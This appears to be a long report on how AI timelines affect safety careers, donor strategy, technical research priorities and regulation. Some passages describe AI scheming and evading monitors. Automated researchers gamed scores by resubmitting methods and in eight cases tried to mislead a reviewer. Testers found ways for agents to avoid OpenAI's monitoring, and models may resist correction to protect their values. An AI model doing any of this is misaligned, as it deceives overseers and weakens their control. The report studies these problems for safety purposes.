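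Doing a PhD doesn't have to mean a long delay before starting research. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* likens it to an entry-level research job, although American students may spend much of their first year or two in classes.

Policy is different because a student may need a government job or political contacts before having any influence. *Policy career planning* warns that a six-year PhD before doing anything useful is a poor fit if the next one to four years are critical. A student who expects early arrival could look for a junior policy job or a short fellowship instead. Running for a minor political office makes more sense if advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because by then it might have led to a more powerful office.

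### People changing careers

Mid-career changers may be able to contribute within months, especially if they already have a skill that safety organisations need. Todd recommends taking a short course on the main problems, talking to people at possible employers, and applying for both jobs and fellowships, which can last from three months to two years. The organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed often lacked managers, accountants, recruiters and other operations staff. They also needed people in communications and policy, so a career changer does not have to become a machine-learning researcher.

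Many of these jobs have far more good applicants than places. Todd suggests that people who receive no offers spend a year or two learning a relevant skill in another organisation. That plan is reasonable if advanced AI arrives in the 2030s but weak if it arrives in 2027, in which case donating or building political support from an existing job may achieve more.

Experience helps partly because safety organisations have few people to supervise beginners. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They reported a shortage of senior researchers who could train others, so employers preferred people who could work independently from the start. Senior engineers also got more from AI programming tools, because they could recognise badly designed code that beginners accepted.

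Teichman found that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs didn't understand how government works. A civil servant who learns enough about AI may therefore be useful sooner than an AI researcher who has to learn how agencies and legislatures make decisions. However, Teichman interviewed fewer people about policy than about technical work.

### How long does it take to train a researcher?

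Training an independent researcher usually takes more than one short course. MATS runs fellowships that pair new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows felt after the ten-week main programme that their research was just gaining momentum, and they were far from having strong results to publish. Many said they first produced work they could show to others during the extension that followed.

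A survey of former MATS fellows in the third quarter of 2025 fits this pattern. About 39 of 53 respondents from cohorts 6.0 to 7.1 (74%) had published something since taking part, compared with 12 of 33 (36%) from the two most recent cohorts, 8.0 and 8.1. Earlier fellows had had longer to publish, though the cohorts may have differed in other ways. Former fellows chose whether to answer, so the true publication rates are probably lower.

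Publishing a paper does not show that someone can choose their own research questions. Employers told Teichman that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A programme that starts in early 2027 could help capable people find jobs that year, but few complete beginners would be leading research by December.

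Trainers preparing for 2027 should therefore concentrate on people who already have most of the necessary skills. Some employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Trainers preparing for later dates should put more effort into producing mentors. Suppose there are 100 mentors at the start of 2027, and each mentor, including the new ones, trains another every four years. If nobody leaves, there will still be only 100 at the end of 2027, but there will be 400 by the end of 2034 and 3,200 by the end of 2046.

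What trainers teach should also depend on the date. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to write code and run experiments, as AI takes over these tasks. Research judgement should keep its value for longer. A course that mainly teaches people to carry out someone else's experiments might be useful in 2027 and obsolete by 2031.

### Founders

A new organisation can help with an early arrival if it has a narrow task and experienced staff. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, looks for founders itself when it finds an important gap but no good applicants to fill it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 hiring appeal by its staff, lists possible projects such as a trusted scorecard for AI companies, better ways to monitor AI systems' reasoning, and more specialised outside auditors. An earlier Coefficient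 advertisement, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, sought recruiters to find these founders.

An auditor that opened in early 2027 and used existing tests might have results within months, but an organisation that needs to win the trust of several governments would probably take longer. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that building a strong AI safety community in China is most valuable for later scenarios, because the work would take a long time and China is more likely to lead by then. Founders who choose such a project still need to start early, because more funding in 2035 could not replace eight years of working relationships.

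### Should donors spend now or invest?

Donors can save their money for later, which workers can't do with their hours. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should invest now and give away most of their money while AI is rapidly improving itself. They think the investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times and then pay for AI workers to do research.

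Carol N (2026) argued in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that large donors should give 30–50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. MacAskill's figure was about 5%, which Carol N took from an unpublished draft. Carol N was writing for Manifund, a platform that distributes donations and would benefit if people gave sooner.

The main disagreement is whether other people's giving will grow faster than a donor's investments. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the total that everyone gives, as in the logarithmic model from the previous section, then:

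value of saving ÷ value of giving now = (growth of investment ÷ growth of total giving) × *g* × *s*

Here *g* is how much more a dollar buys later, and *s* is the chance the donor can still use it to help. In Carol N's example, a donor can give $1 billion now, half of that year's $2 billion total, or wait until it grows to $10 billion. By then total giving has risen 500-fold, to $1 trillion a year. The first term is 10 ÷ 500, or 0.02, so a later dollar would have to buy at least 50 times as much to justify waiting.

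If total giving rose only tenfold, the first term would be 1. With a 70% chance of still being able to help, a later dollar would need to buy only 1.4 times as much as a dollar given now to match it, so saving could easily be better.

Some evidence suggests that giving is growing quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $550 million of donations in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and the list may count some money twice. If they are roughly right, a dollar invested in 2025 would need to more than triple in a year to keep pace with giving.

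Much more money may follow. *The Counterfactual*, a newsletter, values the OpenAI Foundation's shares at $180 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that a February 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion and that all seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. But much of that may go to other causes. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that Dario Amodei presented the pledge as a response to inequality. Carol N's trillion dollars a year is therefore far from certain.

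### How fast can donors use the money?

Money can sit unused because funders lack people to choose good projects. Coefficient expected to give about $1 billion for AI work in 2026. Its staff estimated that one new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, perhaps over $100 million. They said that when Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, that money usually went unspent for another year.

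A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* objected that five existing organisations could each use another $10 million well. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some organisations want other funders, some extra spending would not meet Coefficient's standard, and some requests were still waiting for review. Even if the commenter was right, the five would use only $50 million, or 5% of Coefficient's expected spending on AI. The objection is stronger for smaller donors, who could fill one of these gaps without hiring a large staff.

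More money can sometimes relieve a shortage of people. Todd says METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. At two a quarter, all 30 would take almost four years. Better salaries could help METR hire technical staff who would otherwise work for AI companies, and more computing power would let its staff run more experiments.

Some opportunities for donors also expire. *We need unhobbled donors* argued before the 2026 US midterm elections that a dollar donated that year could buy things that a dollar donated in 2028 could not, such as influence while politicians were forming their views on AI. Those elections are now over, so money saved for them can't achieve its original purpose.

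### Paying AI to do the work

MacAskill and Davidson's best reason for donors to save money is that AI could remove the difficulty of hiring. A charity that wants 1,000 more researchers today has to find, train and manage them. If AI could do the same work, the charity could run 1,000 copies of it as soon as it had the money. Donors could direct those copies to neglected subjects, including pandemic defence, computer security and methods for understanding how AI systems work.

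This would help only if donors could still trust and control the AI. Carol N argues that giving a very capable AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over. A commenter on that post quotes Mowshowitz as saying that by then people would either have lost already or have so much funding that more would hardly matter. Investing in AI companies might also bring the danger sooner. Carol N suggests that MacAskill is more willing to wait partly because he thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so shaping them could matter more than preventing extinction.

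MacAskill also worries that AI labour may not be enough if philanthropists have to learn from a series of real projects. A thousand AI researchers could design a new institution in a day, but they would still have to wait five years to see how it performed over that time. Giving some money now lets donors make and correct mistakes before they have much more to spend. MacAskill agrees that the best use of money today will often be to prepare donors to give more effectively later.

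Donors who save for a decade may also change their minds about giving. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that these donors could guard against this by irrevocably handing their money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can fund good projects now without needing to find uses for billions of dollars.

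## Which technical safety research is urgent on each horizon?

Testing, monitoring and securing AI models is the most urgent work because it can start reducing risk within a year or two. It might be all that developers have if advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2028. Mathematical theory and new kinds of AI will probably take many years to develop, so they matter most if advanced AI arrives late. AI may speed up this research by doing much of it. In 2026 it became good at fixing faults that a test can measure, but people still have no reliable way to check its work on questions that need judgement.

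### Measures that developers could use at any time

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues favour safeguards that fit the way companies already build AI. They call this approach "anytime" because developers could put the safeguards in place quickly whenever powerful AI arrived.

The plan has two lines of defence against a misaligned AI. Developers first try to train the model to pursue the goals they intend, using other AI systems to find flaws in its answers that a person would miss. Because this training may fail, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does. Developers can build a rough version of either defence soon because neither requires a complete theory of how the model works.

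Shah and colleagues leave out agent foundations (the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems make decisions), the science of deep learning, and formal methods (proofs that a system meets a specification). They think these deserve investment as longer-term bets but should not be a leading company's main plan. They also postpone work on new dangers from superintelligence, and leave governance and structural risks to others.

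Postponing work on those dangers is reasonable only if AI improves fairly smoothly. Shah and colleagues assume it will, meaning that its abilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort put into it. They don't assume that progress will be slow. If research effort grew tenfold in a year, AI could improve smoothly and still pass through several stages in months. Developers could test their safeguards at each stage, but might have only weeks to fix the problems they found.

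Developers also need an argument that a particular model is safe. The easiest argument is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop working, and the hacking results of late 2026 make it hard to use for the most capable models. Developers were still far from being able to certify a model by understanding its inner workings. They therefore have to rely heavily on showing that they would notice and stop harmful actions in time.

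### What must a plan for 2027 contain?

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research asked what safety plan he should give a company that expected to build AGI by 2027. He imagined that the company had promised to follow his plan but would not accept a delay of more than three months.

Hobbhahn thought the company had to achieve at least two things. First, it had to secure its model's weights, the numbers in a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards. He wanted at least level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale by the time AI could replace a top researcher. Second, the company had to make sure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, wasn't successfully scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). If people could trust that AI, it could help make its successors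 safe.

Hobbhahn assumed that there would be no scientific breakthrough, major treaty or new kind of AI before 2027. The most important part of the plan therefore contains improved versions of existing tools:

- keeping models' reasoning readable, and monitoring it along with their actions;
- controls that still work if the model is scheming;
- research on when and why models scheme;
- better safety tests, and stronger physical and computer security.

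Better training methods, interpretability and a stronger safety culture come next. Hobbhahn gave fundamental research low priority because relying on it to finish in time seemed too risky.

One reader objected that the plan assumed governments would not act. The plan therefore left out work that might persuade them to, such as demonstrating dangerous abilities and explaining the risks to senior officials. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see a plan built around governments.

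Another reader thought the plan said too little about giving AI the right goals. Catching a scheming model helps only if the company then stops using it, and a company in a close race might keep using it. The gap is serious because Hobbhahn had assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing.

Hobbhahn also wrote that leaving out any of the most important measures would very likely be catastrophic. A reader replied that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first such AI from scheming successfully, even without other controls. Hobbhahn agreed that he had overstated the point and said he meant that the remaining risk would be unacceptably high. Part of the plan is therefore still worth having, and a company with little time should put in place whatever measures it can.

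### How soon could each kind of research help?

Researchers rarely put dates on technical safety research. Hobbhahn's assumptions covered two to three years, and he thought companies probably could not meet every recommendation for level 5 security in that time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) think AI may soon be able to do practical research on failures that people already know how to measure. Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, would hand over to AI theoretical work that might take people decades. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a short-term and a long-term stage for a new kind of AI but gives no years for either.

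The table's time horizons start in December 2026. Its entries for five years and beyond are rough extrapolations from these researchers' views, and none of the researchers has published them as forecasts.

| Research | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | More tests for known failures | Tests for failures that appear only in long tasks | Tests for new kinds of AI | Tests for new kinds of AI |
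| Monitoring and readable reasoning | Wider use inside companies | Useful if AI still reasons in words | Doubtful in its present form | Doubtful in its present form |
| Interpretability | Supporting evidence | Better monitors | Perhaps a check for hidden aims | Perhaps enough understanding to certify a model |
| Securing weights | Partial protection | Perhaps level 5 | Level 5, with regular upgrades | Level 5, with regular upgrades |
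| Training methods for current models | Fixes for measurable failures | Fixes for some rarer failures | Uncertain for much stronger AI | Uncertain for much stronger AI |
| Proofs and theory | Clearer questions | Partial results | Perhaps practical methods, with AI's help | Perhaps practical methods even without it |
| Scientist AI | A first guardrail built on an existing model | Small systems built from scratch | Perhaps a full-scale system | A full-scale system, if the design works |

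Testing is urgent because developers need it to find out whether their other safeguards work. Hobbhahn guessed that building tests for monitoring and control would take at least as much work as developing the methods. If advanced AI arrived late, most of these tests would no longer be useful, because developers have to replace them as models improve, but skill in designing tests still would be.

Readable reasoning could disappear sooner. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people and other AI systems can monitor. Developers might switch to designs that reason in a form people can't read, or a model might learn to write down something other than its real reasons. To prevent this, Hobbhahn would accept twice the running cost for normal uses and up to five times for high-stakes ones. Work on keeping reasoning readable and accurate could be extremely valuable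 in 2028 and worth little in 2046. Monitoring an AI's actions depends less on how it reasons.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, could stay useful across several generations of models if developers keep using neural networks. In 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that it could not yet catch a misaligned model that was trying to pass its tests. The ability to catch such models would be especially useful if advanced AI arrives late, because AI might by then be much better at behaving well only while people are watching.

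Security would help with almost any AI stored as a file. Some protections take a few years to develop, so companies have to start work before they need them. But protecting the file isn't enough. One reader of Hobbhahn's post pointed out that an untrustworthy employee could leak an idea for a more efficient model much more easily than steal the model itself.

Developers can quickly apply new training methods to existing models, but these methods can also create problems. Hobbhahn had not expected training to give models values so strong that the models would scheme to protect them. A model that defends good values in this way may also resist correction if its developers have made a mistake. The danger grows with the model's abilities, so a method's success on today's models is limited evidence that it will work on much more capable ones.

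### Scientist AI: a quick version and a slow one

Most leading AI companies are building agents, which are systems that plan and act to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would only estimate what is true. One part would generate possible explanations for the evidence, and another would answer questions by weighting each explanation by its probability. For example, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and an automatic safety check would block the action if that probability was too high.

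In the short-term stage, developers would adapt an existing model into a guardrail. In the long-term stage, they would build a new system from scratch that never learned to imitate people or seek rewards, which Bengio and colleagues see as the main ways AI acquires dangerous aims. They want researchers to work on both stages at once, so that the best available version keeps improving regardless of when advanced AI arrives. Like Shah and colleagues, they want something ready at any time, but they make the long-term research part of the main plan.

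Scientist AI might arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so a version built from scratch would have to match the leading companies' models, which are extremely expensive and improve quickly. The short-term version avoids much of that cost by starting from an existing model, but it inherits that model's flaws.

In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical argument by a team under Bengio for the safety of such a system. A proof can strengthen the case for the design before anyone builds it at full scale. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a real network would only approximate the ideal one, so developers would still need to measure its errors. They also warned that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying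 out the answers. Even a successful Scientist AI would therefore need limits on who could use it and how.

### Could AI do the research instead?

If AI could do safety research reliably, many of these waits would be much shorter. Suppose a research programme would take people 20 years, and AI can do 80% of the work 50 times faster. AI's share takes about four months, but the remaining 20% takes people four years, for a total of 4.3 years. If AI can do 95% of the work, the total falls to 1.4 years.

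Hobbhahn hoped that the first AI to greatly speed up research would compress 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. That would be possible only if less than 1% of the work still had to be done at human speed, so even a small amount of slow checking could use up most of the available time.

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 showed how much AI can do when it has a clear score to improve. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April study in which a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score was 0 if the stronger model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its best possible performance.

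Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, subjects they had not used to develop it. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, it made no statistically significant difference. That was a single early trial, but Anthropic thinks its automated researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

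In August, Chen and colleagues gave teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 the more practical task of reducing ten known failures in smaller models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. Each copy proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the AI had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

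The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. AI's best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result still matters because trial and error by AI is cheap. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, against about $4 an hour for each AI researcher. Excluding the chips for the experiments, a team of five AI researchers working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day.

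They then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the safety of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This looks like a first step towards AI making its successor safe, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the same measure that Chen and colleagues used for the comparison, and the early version had already received some safety training. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the method might work much less well between models further apart in capability.

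An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, a researcher resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of these attempts became a final result. But the monitor used the same model as the researchers, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's bad intentions still tend to show in its written reasoning. If later models' reasoning became unreadable, people would lose one of the best ways to check AI's safety research just as they came to depend on that research.

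### What people still can't check

Safety research done by AI could go badly wrong even if the AI did not cheat or scheme. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on questions that have no clear test and that people often judge badly, such as whether good behaviour in an experiment means that a model will behave well in the outside world. If developers train AI on human approval, it learns to produce answers that people like, and the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss. Later work can correct such mistakes in most sciences, but in safety research a mistake might become clear only after a company has released a dangerous system.

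Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also worry about how developers combine evidence. As an invented example, suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on one shared assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

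Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the work, arguing in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much safety research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of judging. The August results fit this argument, since Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that a test could measure. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating less measurable work. The 2026 experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can improve a safety score, but weak evidence that it can decide whether a model is safe.

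A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that work on making AI more capable can rely on objective measures such as revenue, while safety work depends on fallible human judgement. AI might therefore speed up capabilities work more than safety work, which could make AI more dangerous overall.

Slow experiments would widen the gap. Chen and colleagues could try many methods in their two-day experiment because each took about half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each test took three days, a team of five AI researchers would need 90 days to try 150 methods.

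People should therefore prioritise work that AI can't yet do reliably, such as designing tests, which METR found models do poorly. People also need better ways to check AI's conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI problems that researchers have solved too recently for the answers to be in its training data. Developers could start such trials now to learn how often AI's judgement is wrong before relying on it.

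AI could free people to do more of this work. Anthropic wants to give AI well-defined problems so that its researchers have more time for vaguer, riskier ones. Shah and colleagues also support automating safety research where possible, but as a way to speed up the work, not as the main goal. Their approach is safer than planning to automate nearly everything, because the work people had done would still be useful if AI turned out to be untrustworthy.

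### Is there still time for theory?

The best reason to keep working on theory is that current methods may fail on AI that exceeds human level, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. Developers have mostly tested these methods on models that people can still supervise and that often misbehave openly. Monitoring and testing might therefore help developers build the first automated researcher safely, but not its successors.

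Researchers may also have time to finish theoretical work after AGI arrives but before a far stronger and more dangerous system does. Scott Alexander estimates a 50% chance that this gap will be at least ten years.

The case against theory is that time spent on it could go to problems in existing models. One reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suspected that theorists were looking for reasons to continue. A theorist who could move to testing or security within weeks gives up the most by continuing, while someone who would need years to become useful in another field gives up less.

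Nesov's argument for handing unfinished theory to AI has become stronger in one respect since April 2025, because AI has become good enough at mathematics that it might quickly prove a well-defined theorem about safe AI. Deciding what the theorem should say would be much harder. A flawless proof could give false confidence if its definition of "safe" left out the behaviour people were worried about.

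Theorists who expect advanced AI to arrive early should therefore concentrate on defining the problem. Another reader advised postponing projects that need a lot of programming until AI makes programming cheap. Theorists may not need the leading companies' support. The researcher John Wentworth argued that outsiders could do the work if at least one company kept selling access to its best models.

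Theorists who expect advanced AI in the 2040s have more reason to attempt a complete theory. They can test parts of it on several generations of AI and abandon definitions that don't work. They should still start now, since each attempt builds on the last.

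## Which laws, agreements and institutions could be ready in time?

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, governments will have to rely mostly on existing laws, company promises and emergency plans they have already drafted. A new law as ambitious as the EU's AI Act could be working by 2035, and a worldwide treaty with inspections might be working by 2045. Writing technical standards, training inspectors and getting rival powers to agree can take longer than passing a law.

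### How long have real measures taken?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023 and the Council gave its final approval in May 2024. The law's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, were due to start in August 2026.

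The EU postponed those duties through an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Another law firm, CMS, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to countries' slowness in setting up national authorities. Companies and regulators still lacked much of what they needed to apply a law that lawmakers had finished two years earlier.

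The delay barely weakened protection against catastrophe, because the rules for general-purpose models stayed in place. The amendment also shows that the EU can legislate faster. It took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act, though agreeing to give companies more time is easier than agreeing on new duties.

American states have moved faster, partly because they require less. California's law on the most advanced AI, SB 53, began as a bill in January 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the final vote on 13 September and enactment on 29 September, and the law took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each model they release. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standard for these disclosures,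 so nobody had to write one before the law could take effect.

One year understates the political effort behind SB 53, because California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, the effort took almost two years. New York's similar RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025, but the governor negotiated changes that were not final until March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

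The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have been far slower. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* begins in 2013, when members of a convention on conventional weapons agreed to hold an informal meeting. An official expert group followed, and its listed sessions from 2017 to 2023 total only 62 days. The 20 days of meetings in 2021 ended without a substantive report.

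In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, members of the UN arms convention told the group to draft rules on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that a binding protocol at least "remains a possibility".

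Two earlier protocols to the same convention, on blinding lasers and on unexploded munitions, each took almost three years to come into force after adoption. If countries adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028, it might come into force in late 2031.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, took about as long. A working group in Geneva began preparing it in 1980, negotiators agreed on the text in 1992, and the treaty came into force in April 1997. Countries used the four years after the signing to set up an agency and train its inspectors. Two rivals can complete a treaty faster. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, and their treaty came into force in June 1988, even though the talks broke down for more than a year.

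Emergency laws can pass within days. The UK government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and the bill became law on 25 March. Officials had a head start because they had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic.

The last column of the table shows when a similar measure would take effect if work on it began in January 2027.

| Measure | Start | Effect | Time taken | If begun in January 2027 |
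|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 days | January 2027 |
| EU amendment | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | September 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | January 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 years | April 2031 |
| US–Soviet missile treaty | November 1981 | June 1988 | 6.5 years | Mid-2033 |
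| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.6 years | August 2033 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years | Early 2044 |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Perhaps late 2031 | 18 years | Early 2045 |

These dates are optimistic as forecasts because the table leaves out failures such as SB 1047, and the UN rules may fail too. Forecaster A from the earlier examples gives AI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years. On that forecast, a law that takes 6.6 years would have about a 60% chance of being ready in time, and a treaty that takes 17 years would have about a 30% chance, assuming both efforts succeed. For forecaster B, who expects AI later, the chances are about 87% and 63%.

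### What would be in force in 2027, 2035 and 2045?

These measures can be compared using Taylor and MacAskill's three dates for the full automation of AI research. The entries assume that governments start work on the new measures in January 2027, and that this work succeeds and takes as long as it did for the precedents.

| Measure | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | In force, unless Congress overrides them | In force, if lawmakers keep them up to date | Possibly obsolete |
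| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | In force, if lawmakers keep them up to date | Possibly obsolete |
| EU high-risk duties | In force for stand-alone systems, for four weeks | In force | Possibly obsolete |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | In draft | Perhaps in force, perhaps voluntary | Perhaps in force |
| New law as complex as the AI Act | Not ready | In force for about two years | In force |
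| New US–China treaty with inspections | Not ready | In force for about two years | In force |
| New worldwide treaty with inspections | Not ready | Not ready | In force for a year or two |

The US–China entry for 2035 is the most doubtful, because no rival powers have yet negotiated inspections of advanced AI. American and Soviet negotiators, by comparison, could count missiles and had decades of experience with arms control.

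Congress could also remove some existing protections. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that period began in 2027 and covered the California and New York laws, it would suspend them until 2030, during years when they might be needed most. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. If advanced AI arrived early, giving up state laws for these federal powers would be a good exchange, provided Congress passed the bill soon and the government had people able to judge the models. A draft is only weak evidence against RAND's low expectations of comprehensive federal action within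 five to ten years.

### What can help if advanced AI comes early?

Company commitments are the quickest measure because a company can adopt one without waiting for a legislature. It can also abandon one quickly, especially if a competitor is ahead. California's SB 53 makes this harder by requiring large developers to follow the plans they publish. The state can therefore enforce commitments that used to be voluntary, although this has little effect if a company's plan contains few of them.

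Outside evaluators can check what a company does before the public sees a model. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the evaluators' reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

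This kind of access can produce results in weeks. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

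An AI company's evaluators have less power than bank examiners. A bank can't remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. An AI company's evaluators have access only because the company agreed to it, and they can't stop the company from using a dangerous model. Legislators could fix part of this weakness with a short law guaranteeing access, which would be much quicker than building a new regulator.

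Incident reporting can alert officials to problems that a company might prefer to keep quiet. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among the main features of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. New York will send the reports to its financial regulator, where a new office will run the RAISE Act, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Using an existing agency saves years, but the new office needs staff who can understand a report about, say, a model that copied itself to another company's servers, and who know whom to call.

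What happens after that call is the least developed part. A government could now draft an emergency law that specifies who may order a data centre to stop running a model, what evidence they need and how soon a court must review the order. Such powers could help a leader seize control, so the draft should include a date when they expire. The Coronavirus Act, for example, made most of its temporary powers expire after two years.

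Some governments have begun to think about such plans. In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank held a one-day workshop where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody could control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concluded in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments should start preparing for all of them, including AGI within five years, and warned that AGI could arrive in as little as one or two. Their report appeared in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop. A government that expected AGI in 2027 would not have time for many exercises at that pace.

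### What does a later arrival make possible?

With ten years or more, a government could create a licensing body that decides whether a company may train or release a powerful model. The body would need reliable tests and staff who could challenge the company's own experts. Experience with the AI Act suggests that developing tests and training staff takes longer than passing a law. A government that hopes to license models in 2035 should therefore start training staff several years before it passes the licensing law.

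Treaties with verification also become realistic. Inspectors would probably have to track chips and data centres, because an AI model is a file that someone can copy and so can't be counted like a missile. Chips with built-in safeguards could help, but manufacturers would first have to design them and governments would have to require them. Replacing most of the chips in use would then take several more years.

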